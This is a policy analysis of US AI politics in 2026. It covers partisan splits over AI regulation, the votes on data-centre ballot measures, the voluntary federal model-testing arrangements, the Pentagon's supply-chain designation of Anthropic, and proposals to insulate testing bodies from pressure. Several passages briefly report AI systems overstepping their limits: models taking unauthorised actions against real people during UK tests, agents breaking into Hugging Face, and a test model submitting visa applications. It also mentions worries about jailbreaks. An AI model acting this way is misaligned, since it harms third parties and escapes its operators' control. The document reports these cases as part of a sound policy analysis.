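Trump, David Sacks and Senator Ted Cruz represent the Republican Party's technology-aligned wing, which wants AI companies to build faster under fewer rules. In September 2026 Trump dismissed new safety warnings as the work of "negative forces", Basu reports. Populist Republicans are more suspicious of large technology companies. Senator Josh Hawley was investigating AI's "existential risk" that month, and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida has opposed Trump's efforts to override state laws.

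The White House has also clashed with Utah Republicans, telling them it categorically opposed a state safety bill, according to POLITICO's *Poll* (2026). Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, told POLITICO that most Republican voters did not accept that having no regulation was best.

Some Republicans belong to neither wing of the party. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected an emergency moratorium on AI development but proposed a summit with Trump and AI companies. Senator John Thune worked with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on a plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. Mike Rogers, the Trump ally who lost Michigan's Senate race, said a warning from Anthropic's chief executive had convinced him that "we must slow down development".

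Few Democrats now oppose AI regulation outright, so the party's pro-industry wing is easier to see in disputes over particular bills. Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren opposed SB 1047, Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and Jared Polis signed a milder replacement for Colorado's AI law. But Newsom later signed SB 53, which some AI companies opposed.

The pro-regulation wing is broad, and its proposals differ as much from one another as some of them do from Thune's. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, want to ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for violators. Senator Chris Van Hollen has asked OpenAI to open its models to federal safety reviews. Senator Ruben Gallego wants a bipartisan committee with subpoena power.

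Gage divides AI politics into six factions instead of two parties. In this account, left-wing "AI Populists" and right-wing "MAGA Populists" ally against the "Tech Right" over data centres.

### How an issue becomes partisan

**Cues from leaders.** Many voters know little about AI policy and may adopt the position of a politician they trust. In May 2026, *National Tracking Poll* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), found that 77% of 750 Republican voters supported government tests of AI systems before release after being told that Trump was considering them. A month later, the AI Policy Institute found that 64% of Republicans supported a formal review. Trump's name may explain part of the difference, but so might the first question's emphasis on national security. A proper test would ask a random half of the sample about "Trump's plan" and the other half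 about the same plan without his name.

Democratic leaders have also been sending stronger cues. On 10 September 2026, *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* (Winsor, 2026) called them reluctant to take up public anger at technology companies. By late October this was changing, according to *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026), which describes a study of 21 possible Democratic presidential candidates. Their mentions of technology on X had nearly quadrupled since the start of the year. Reset Tech, which campaigns for technology regulation, sponsored the study. The most common subjects included data centres and phone bans in schools, so the study shows Democrats becoming more critical of technology, but not necessarily more interested in preventing catastrophes.

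Conservatives use "woke AI" for systems they think promote progressive politics. The phrase can make safety rules look like part of a dispute over race, gender and free speech. Biden's 2023 executive order made that connection easier to draw because it dealt with discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities. The 2024 Republican platform said the order imposed "Radical Leftwing Ideas" on AI. Trump later signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government.

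"Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who expects AI to cause a disaster. Sacks wrote in August 2025 that the doomers' predictions had been wrong. Speakers can use the word to dismiss a warning without discussing the evidence, but it does not describe only one party, since Hawley and Sanders both worry about AI's existential risks. Opponents of the industry use labels in the same way, as with the nickname "Data Center Darline" in South Carolina's Senate race, from which voters learn nothing about safety testing.

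AI could become more partisan if voters connect it with an issue that already divides them. Annenberg found that 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. That 18-point gap is much wider than most of the gaps on safety. Park reports that young adults are driving a rise in concern about AI's effect on the environment, another issue that has long divided the parties.

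### The data-centre votes of November 2026

Opposition to data centres has so far united voters from different parties. On 3 November, voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*). They approved 27 measures against data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The approved measures included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. The industry's only success was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

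The results covered Republican-leaning states such as Ohio and Kansas as well as Democratic ones such as California and Illinois. They do not show how members of each party voted, but winning so many contests in such different places would be hard with one party's voters alone. The places were not a random sample, because a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised.

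Mihm (2026), in *AI may reverse political polarization*, suggests that this shared hostility could reduce polarisation, at the risk of a new kind of groupthink. Whether the hostility would help AI safety policy is less clear, because a town's ban on a data centre need not change how developers test their models. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, reports that voters' concerns included energy bills, land use and the economic effects of AI development.

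Some voters seem to connect data centres with AI regulation. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 57% would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules, but 38% would if the alternative came with mandatory safeguards. Those safeguards included worker protections and transparency as well as measures against extreme risks, so the poll does not show which of them reduced support for a ban.

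### Did industry money deepen the divide?

The best evidence that political donations contributed to the partisan divide comes from the company ratings. OpenAI's reputation split along party lines during the same two years in which its leaders gave large sums to Trump's causes. Voters may have come to associate the company with one party because the donations were visible. But TikTok's reputation moved in the same direction, and Trump had helped it by delaying a ban. Favourable treatment from a president could therefore give a company a partisan reputation even if it donated nothing.

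The main election networks supported candidates of both parties and had good reason to avoid a partisan split, since a federal law needs support from both. Voters also probably learned little about either party's position on AI safety from Leading the Future's advertisements about immigration.

Some groups that favour regulation want a clearer contrast between the parties. Gage describes AI Populists who want to make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry's money. One of their groups, Tomorrow Together, has a leader who worked on Harris's 2024 campaign, and all six candidates it targeted in November were Republicans. The next Congress could also be more divided over AI safety because most of the Republicans Public First supported lost, though their losses probably owed more to a strong year for Democrats than to anyone's spending.

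The timing is also evidence against money as the main cause of the partisan gap. The gap among local officials was already 32 points in 2022, three years before the large AI super PACs existed. Voters' trust in the government reversed when the presidency changed hands, and the gap on safety itself was still modest in the autumn of 2026, after most of the election spending. A stronger test would compare how opinion changed during the campaign in districts with many AI-funded advertisements and in similar districts with few.

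Industry influence might instead have widened the gap between Republican voters and their leaders on AI regulation. Navigator found that 61% of Republicans wanted more of it, while Trump has asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" standard. Sacks's phone call in May 2026 is an example of how an investor could help maintain that gap. But Trump's general dislike of regulation could produce the same gap without industry influence, and Republicans who want AI rules may vote mainly on other issues.

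## Federal safety testing under commercial and partisan pressure

Most voters in both parties want the government to test powerful AI models. A test protects the public only if its terms still hold when a company or a president dislikes the result. Congress has not set those terms by law, so since 2024 the federal government has tested frontier models mainly under agreements that developers could refuse and each administration could rewrite.

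### Four questions about a safety standard

A safety standard is independent if neither the developer nor the officials in power can change it to suit a particular case. Four questions help to judge this:

1. Who sets the threshold?
2. Who can change it?
3. Who sees the result?
4. What follows if a model fails?

Suppose an agency tests each new model by having it attack 50 simulated computer networks, and treats any model that breaks into 20 or more as dangerous. If a model breaks into 23 and its developer persuades the agency to raise the limit to 25, the model passes without becoming any safer. If only the agency and the developer see the score, nobody else can object. And if failing has no consequences, the developer can release the model without asking for a higher limit.

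Developers can exert commercial pressure by refusing a voluntary test, delaying it or negotiating over its terms. The administration can exert partisan pressure when it redefines what counts as dangerous, rewards companies it likes and punishes those it doesn't. An elected president is entitled to change policy, so a new danger threshold that applies to every company is not necessarily an abuse, but treating two companies with the same test result differently because of their politics would be.

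### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after President Biden signed his AI order. The order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but it did not say which test results were unacceptable. The institute could test a model itself only if the developer agreed. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024, while other developers stayed out without penalty. The institute published summaries of its tests on a model from each of the two companies later that year.

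President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement. The institute survived, but no statute defined its mission, so the new administration could change that mission without Congress. Wired reported in March 2025 that researchers who worked with the institute had received new instructions to reduce "ideological bias" in models, and that the instructions no longer mentioned "AI safety" or "AI fairness".

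In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to focus on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to be the industry's main contact in government. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that observers expected the center to move from AI safety to speeding up AI, but that it kept testing models and published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

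The July 2025 order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" required agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral, and to write these requirements into their contracts. A company that broke the terms could lose the contract and have to pay the cost of replacing its model, whereas failing one of CAISI's safety tests carried no penalty. Neutrality is also harder to measure than a model's ability to break into a network, which gives officials more room to favour or punish a company.

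### Mythos and the May agreements

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find security flaws, made that position harder to maintain in the spring of 2026. Anthropic had withheld Mythos from the public, but this caution contained the danger for no more than a few weeks. By early May, Axios reported, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's ability to find such flaws.

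That month the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which had stayed out of such agreements for almost two years, would let CAISI test their models before and after release. The department had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's directions and Trump's AI plan. The renegotiation showed that an administration could change the terms of testing to match its policies.

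CAISI's leadership was just as easy to change. Officials reportedly pushed out a new director, Collin Burns, after four days, and Chris Fall replaced him. Burns had worked at Anthropic, which was then suing the Defense Department. That may explain his removal, but Axios reports no official reason. A testing body whose director can lose the job within a week is poorly placed to report unwelcome findings to the White House.

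### The June order

Trump cancelled the first version of his testing order on 21 May, after calls from David Sacks and others. The order he signed on 2 June cut the review period from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. According to BGR, a lobbying firm, the only other notable change was that the signed order put the commerce secretary, a political appointee, between the White House and the standards agency that houses CAISI.

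Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR, called the result a "minor win" for the industry (BGR, 2026). He thought Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document. This is a fair reading of the text, but 60 fewer days could matter a good deal to the people running the tests.

The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the main decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), who uses classified tests to determine which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other "trusted partners", whom they choose together with the government. This can be well before the model's public release.

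The threshold therefore determines only which models officials may examine. The order sets no safety standard for release and does not say what should happen if a review finds something alarming. It covers only hacking ability, so it would not apply to a model that was good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking. The law firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, warned developers that taking part, though voluntary, might become an industry norm.

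### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to share Fable 5 or Mythos 5 with any foreign national anywhere in the world. He relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic, which had released Fable 5 widely only that week, disabled both models for all customers.

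*US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* (Asokan, 2026) reports that officials worried users could "jailbreak" the models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June and wrote that Anthropic had worked with the government to address the risks. The episode lasted 18 days, which is very fast for a regulator, but the government had published no threshold that would have let another developer predict either the ban or its end.

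The government also worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave officials early access to a cybersecurity model later that month. Both reviews were voluntary, but what had happened to Anthropic gave developers good reason to think it was safer to agree to a review than to refuse.

### The framework that the White House did not publish

The June order gave officials 60 days to work out the details. On 4 August they presented a framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies, but the White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this decision "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

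Most of what outsiders know comes from people who heard about the meeting. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models (those the developer does not let others download) that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers were to submit models nearly ready for launch, and officials from several agencies would review them. The framework also appeared to limit access to the model by the developer's own employees during the review, which would address the danger that a company would use a powerful model internally before anyone else had checked it.

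Smaller developers complained that the government was shaping the market through talks with a few dominant firms. Some smaller companies had travelled to Washington for the meeting, but Nolan's source said only a handful of firms were in the room when officials discussed the framework.

The framework appeared to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This could help smaller developers by sparing them a review, or hurt them if cautious customers came to prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. It would also exclude the Chinese open-weight models that most worry policymakers in Washington, although a voluntary American review was unlikely to reach those.

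Both critics and defenders of the industry objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than Biden's approach.

Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, requested the government's records and sued to obtain them. In September it received 132 pages, which revealed little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

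The government has good reasons to keep some details secret. If it published its exact hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them, and criminals could learn which weaknesses officials worry about. These reasons do not explain why the public cannot know who conducts a review, how long it lasts or what happens afterwards. Britain's AI Security Institute has been more open. In August it disclosed that two American models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests. The disclosure embarrassed the institute as well as the developers, because the institute had given the models internet access and turned off some of their safeguards.

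### The Super Intelligence Force

The September accord left more of the checking to the companies. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not among the six companies that signed. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored security concerns from its staff months before its agents broke into Hugging Face (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord calls for an internal safety team, but such a team is of little use if managers in a hurry can overrule it.

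On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office and was formerly a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. None of the four comes from CAISI or the Commerce Department. The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026).

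The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, but members did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. The force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

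Michael is building the system through which companies will report such incidents, so Anthropic will report its failures to a senior official of the department it is suing. The force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk. If those advisers are the council that Sacks leads with Michael Kratsios, Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg, who both lobbied against the May order, could help write it.

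In early December the force and the six companies agreed on dates for the accord's commitments, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

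These dates are more specific than anything in the accord, and outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor. But the commitments remain voluntary and have no deadline for auditors to finish. Each company also writes the standards for its own controls, and can do so up to a month after it hires the auditor.

The table applies the four questions to each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who sets the threshold? | Who can change it? | Who sees the result? | What follows from failure? |
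|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order and the AI Safety Institute, 2023–2025 | The president, but only for which models to report | The president | The government, with some summaries published | No set penalty |
| CAISI agreements, 2026 | CAISI and the developer, by agreement | The same two, by renegotiation | CAISI and the developer | No set penalty |
| June order and August framework, 2026 | The director of the NSA, for which models to review | The NSA director or the president | Officials and the developer | Nothing stated in the order |
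| Export controls on Fable 5, June 2026 | The commerce secretary, case by case | The commerce secretary | Commerce and the developer | A ban on access by foreigners |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Each company | Each company | The company, its auditor and its board | No legal penalty |

Only the export controls carried a serious consequence, and they depended entirely on the judgement of officials in one department. None of the arrangements had both a published safety threshold and a known penalty for missing it.

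### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also put pressure on safety rules as a customer. The Defense Department began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts.

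Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its account of the next events on the court's opinion. Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

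Officials can use this label to exclude a supplier whose products might expose the government to dangers such as spying or sabotage. Trump and Hegseth went further, telling every federal agency to permanently stop using Anthropic's products and banning defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

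The government argued that elected officials and the law should decide how the armed forces use a tool, not the company that sells it. It also argued that an AI model differs from a truck because its maker can change how it behaves after the sale. The department said it did not intend to use Claude for the two purposes that Anthropic prohibited, but it objected that Anthropic might restrict the model at a critical moment. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that the department cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses.

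Anthropic said that the government was punishing it for its opinions, in violation of the First Amendment, and had not followed proper procedures. It argued that if the department disliked the terms, it could have ended the contract and bought another model. Anthropic also pointed out that the department had contradicted itself by calling Claude a danger while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months. Several groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic, including retired military officers, employees of OpenAI and Google, and TechNet, the trade association that had opposed SB 1047.

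The government's worry about later changes to a model is reasonable and would justify not buying Claude, but it does not justify barring a defence contractor from using Claude for its payroll. The six-month transition is weaker evidence of a bad motive than Anthropic suggested, because an army cannot always replace software immediately.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic explained in a court brief that it filed two cases because the department had used two different statutes (Anthropic, 2026). A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case continued. On 27 August, the same court ruled that the government had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. The judge called the record the government submitted to justify its actions "slim".

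The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation, then upheld it 2–1 on 25 September, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also rejected the company's constitutional arguments.

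The department can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and the work contractors do for it, but the California ruling set aside the parallel designation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The administration did not always treat Anthropic as a threat. Two months after the designation, the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and use Anthropic's new models. Anthropic signed the White House accord four days after it lost in the D.C. Circuit. The government may have concluded that Claude was risky for the military but useful elsewhere, or it may have used the designation partly as a bargaining tool.

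### Can a company keep its safety terms?

No court has ordered Anthropic to remove its two restrictions, and it can still sell Claude to anyone who accepts them. But keeping them means losing defence work. Anthropic told the court that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A loss of $1 billion would be about 6% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic could survive that, but a start-up that earned most of its money from the military could not survive losing its contracts, so it would probably accept "any lawful use".

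The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could affect other safety measures. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. A safety regulator would see that ability as a protection, but a general who depends on the model could see it as a weakness. The same is true of training a model to refuse certain requests. The ruling gives a future defence secretary a precedent to cite for treating such measures as supply chain risks, although the judges decided only that the department had enough support in this case.

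Anthropic's terms are not an independent standard either, because the company wrote them, had already loosened them for national security customers, and could loosen them again for a valuable enough contract. The public would be better protected if Congress decided whether the military may use AI for these purposes, since neither a supplier nor a defence secretary could then change the rules alone.

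### Is a voluntary system better because it is quick?

The argument for a voluntary system run by the executive branch is that AI changes faster than Congress can legislate, while officials can revise a test within weeks when a new danger appears. Developers may also share more if they do not expect a penalty, and confidential discussions protect trade secrets and national security.

Officials moved faster than Congress in 2026. They had a testing order within weeks of the alarm over Mythos and a framework two months later, while Congress had passed no frontier safety law by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that most provisions of the SAFE AI Act, a bill with a strong testing system, would take effect only after 18 months. At the current pace, developers could release several generations of models in that time.

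The objection is that companies and politicians can bargain in private over anything officials can change quickly. The 2026 record also supports this. The May draft's review period shrank by two-thirds after a few phone calls, and Anthropic got its models back after private talks with the Commerce Department. Both changes may have been sensible. A 90-day review might have been needlessly long, and Anthropic may have fixed the weakness in its safeguards. But outsiders cannot tell whether officials made these changes for good technical reasons or as favours.

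Suppose two developers submit models that perform equally well on a classified hacking test. Officials clear the first model after ten days but ask for more safeguards on the second, which takes two months. The first developer's president has donated to the White House's causes, while the second developer is suing the government. Officials might have found a real difference between the models' safeguards. But if the threshold, the scores and the reasons are all secret, neither the second developer nor the public can show that officials favoured the first.

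Testing is also less voluntary when the same government buys AI, controls exports and can blacklist suppliers, because a company that refuses a test risks more than bad publicity. Hashim and colleagues think the administration already has what amounts to a licensing system. Thierer, on the opposite side of the debate, says something similar. If they are right, the United States has some of the coercive power of a licensing law without the published rules and appeals that such a law would normally provide.

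Companies can bargain over legislation too, as the amendments to SB 1047 showed, but anyone could compare each version of that bill with Anthropic's letter. Only the government and a few companies can make the same comparison for the August framework.

An agency can act quickly without making its whole process secret. It could update its tests of models' hacking abilities every month and keep their contents classified, yet publish who makes the decision, how long it takes and what happens to a model that fails. There is a strong case for flexibility in how to test for a new danger, but a much weaker one for flexibility in whether a particular company has to meet the standard.

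## Ways to protect safety rules from pressure

Publishing a testing threshold would make it harder for officials to quietly change the threshold for one company. Publication would not reveal who had lobbied them or stop them from owning shares in that company, so lobbying and financial conflicts of interest need separate remedies.

### Hidden influence

**Lobbying.** Federal lobbying reports leave out what companies asked for and which officials they met. Senator Elizabeth Warren's Anti-Corruption and Public Integrity Act, first introduced in 2018, would make lobbyists disclose their meetings and the documents they give officials. Since 2015, Ireland has required lobbyists to name the officials they contacted and state the results they wanted. A similar US rule would make Anthropic and Nvidia disclose their opposite positions on chip exports, which they can now describe in the same words.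 The rule would fail if officials accepted vague answers such as "a balanced framework".

**Donors.** Democrats in Congress have proposed versions of the DISCLOSE Act since 2010. It would make groups that spend at least $10,000 on elections name donors who gave at least that much, even if the money passed through another group. Republicans have blocked it in the Senate, and opponents say it would expose donors to harassment. Enforcement would be difficult because the Federal Election Commission needs four of its six members to agree before it can act, and no party may hold more than three seats.

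Disclosing donors could even help a group that wants to frighten politicians, because the Fairshake strategy depends on legislators knowing who paid. But candidates can also use that information against the donors, as Alex Bores did.

**Meetings.** President Obama published many White House visitor records. Trump ended the practice in 2017, and Biden resumed it. A federal appeals court ruled in 2013 that freedom of information law does not cover records of visits to the president's office. Congress would have a stronger legal basis for requiring meeting logs from the Commerce Department and CAISI, though such logs would not have recorded David Sacks's call to Trump in May 2026.

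### Conflicts of interest

Congress could require officials who work on AI to sell their AI investments. The Food and Drug Administration already bars many of its employees from owning shares in the companies it regulates most heavily. Stakes in private start-ups are harder to sell than ordinary shares, and selling can mean a large tax bill. Most officials can postpone that tax if they have to sell because of a conflict of interest, but temporary "special government employees", as Sacks was, cannot. Letting them postpone it too would make a strict rule easier to accept. The rule would still not affect an official's friendships or hopes of a future job.

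The person who appointed an official can currently waive the conflict-of-interest rules for that official. Congress could ban waivers for industry-wide rules, require the reasons for each waiver to be published, and make waivers expire after a few months. It could also give the final decision to the Office of Government Ethics, but a president can fire that office's director, as Trump did in 2025.

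Waiting periods limit movement between government and industry. Federal law generally stops senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year, but they can still take a job with a company and advise it privately. Warren's bill would bar the largest companies from hiring former senior officials for four years. Biden's ethics pledge barred new appointees from working on matters involving their former employers for two years. A statute would last longer than a pledge, which a president can revoke. Trump revoked Biden's pledge on his first day back in office, and he and Bill Clinton had each cancelled their own pledges just before leaving office, which freed their staff from the restrictions.

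A four-year ban could also drive away the engineers a testing agency most needs, because their knowledge of frontier models would be badly out of date by the time the ban ended. A one-year ban on joining developers whose models they had tested would deter fewer of them and still cover the most worrying case.

### Dependence on company expertise

Higher pay would help the government check what companies tell it. Congress let the Securities and Exchange Commission pay more than the ordinary civil-service scale in 2002. Suppose CAISI hired 100 specialists at a total cost of $400,000 each:

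100 × $400,000 = $40 million a year

That is 40% of the annual budget that the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act proposed for CAISI. The pay would still be less than many frontier researchers earn, so the agency would also depend on people who prefer public service.

Researchers outside AI companies also need computing power. The National AI Research Resource, a federal pilot that began in 2024, gives them access to it. The CREATE AI Act, whose sponsors include Representative Jay Obernolte, would make the programme permanent. Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the pilot, which is a weakness if researchers want to publish findings those companies dislike.

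Funding independent research could improve AI safety tests. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found many AI safety benchmarks mostly reflected a model's general ability. A developer could therefore report progress on safety just by making its model more capable. Researchers who do not work for the developer have more reason to look for this kind of flaw.

One precedent is the Health Effects Institute, which has studied air pollution since 1980 with roughly equal funding from the government and the car industry. In 2000 it confirmed a link between fine particles and early death that industry groups had disputed. The arrangement depends on both sides continuing to pay, so a compulsory levy on frontier AI developers would be a more secure way to fund similar research on AI.

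### Political control and *Trump v. Slaughter*

If Congress created a testing body by statute, a president alone could not abolish it or rewrite its mission. The statute could require the body to publish its thresholds, invite comments before changing them, and explain its reasons. A company or safety group could then challenge an arbitrary change in court. The president could still weaken the body by choosing compliant leaders or asking Congress to cut its budget.

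Fixed terms for those leaders offer less protection than they seem to. The director of the FBI has a ten-year term, but Trump fired James Comey in 2017 after less than four years. Congress used to give some officials stronger protection by letting the president fire them only for a cause such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

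The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) overruled that decision on 29 June by 6 votes to 3. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic FTC commissioner, because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must be able to fire anyone who exercises it for him. The FTC exercises that power by writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them.

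Roberts also argued that independence does not remove politics. In this view, an agency free of the president's control often becomes more dependent on Congress, and voters cannot tell whom to blame when it fails. This applies to AI because companies also lobby the congressional committees that would oversee a testing body.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of agencies without cause. In a separate case the same day, the Supreme Court protected the Federal Reserve's governors from such removal because of the institution's distinct history. It also left open the possibility of some protection for offices whose powers are only "of an investigative and informative nature". The table applies the ruling to existing bodies and possible AI bodies.

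| Body | Main work | Can Congress stop the president from firing its leaders at will? |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | Writes rules, decides cases and sues companies | No |
| Federal Reserve Board | Sets monetary policy and supervises banks | Yes |
| AI licensing agency | Would approve or block models and fine developers | Almost certainly not |
| National Transportation Safety Board | Investigates accidents and recommends changes | Undecided |
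| AI testing body without enforcement powers | Would test models and publish results | Undecided |
| AI testing office within Congress | Would test models and report to legislators | Probably, but it could not enforce the law |

Congress therefore faces a trade-off: the more a body can do to a developer, the more control the president has over the body.

Procedural requirements may give safety rules some protection from political pressure. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a board to have a minimum number of members present, or more than a simple majority, before it acts. Suppose an AI safety board has five members, at most three of them from the president's party, and needs four votes to change a threshold. Members of the president's party could not weaken the threshold without persuading at least one other member.

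The president could fire the two other members, but the remaining three still could not change the threshold, even to tighten it when a new danger appeared. Congress would have to decide what happens when such a board cannot act. Under OpenAI's federal blueprint, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed a deadline. If Congress combined that provision with a voting rule like this one, a president could suspend the safety check just by emptying seats.

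### The accident investigators

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an attractive model because it investigates accidents without regulating anyone. Airlines and manufacturers lend it engineers who know the aircraft, but the board's own staff write the analysis and its members decide the probable cause. An AI board could use a developer's engineers in the same way after an incident like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The NTSB can only recommend changes, which other agencies and companies may reject.

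The NTSB has five members, at most three from one party. Democracy Forward's *Blocking the Unlawful Removal of the Former Vice Chair* explains that a 1974 law lets the president fire members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In May 2025 Trump fired the vice chair, Alvin Brown, without giving a reason, according to a letter from Senator Warner's office (2025). The board then had nearly 1,250 investigations under way in the United States.

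In February 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 45 to give Brown's seat to John DeLeeuw, a pilot and American Airlines executive (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Confirms Trump’s Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat*, 2026). In March the White House fired another member, Todd Inman, who called it a "political hit job." *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a ‘political hit job’* (Funk, 2026) also notes an allegation of misconduct, which, if proven, could be a lawful cause for removal even under the 1974 law. Members now have reason to fear for their jobs if they displease the president, though the firings do not show that anyone changed the findings of an investigation.

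Brown sued, arguing that board members do not exercise substantial executive power, according to AIN (2025). The passage about investigative offices in *Slaughter* gives that argument some support. But Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* reports that the day after *Slaughter*, the justices declined to review the firing of a member of another board, which hears civil servants' appeals. That refusal does not decide Brown's case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump* listed as ongoing in July. Brown's term ends on 31 December 2026, so Brown may win too late to get the job back.

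### Private auditors

Private auditors could check developers without putting every test under the president's control. Ball proposes that the government license several private bodies to certify that developers meet a high standard of care. Developers that chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Competition between the private bodies might produce better ways of testing, but it might also reward the most lenient body. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this "race to the bottom".

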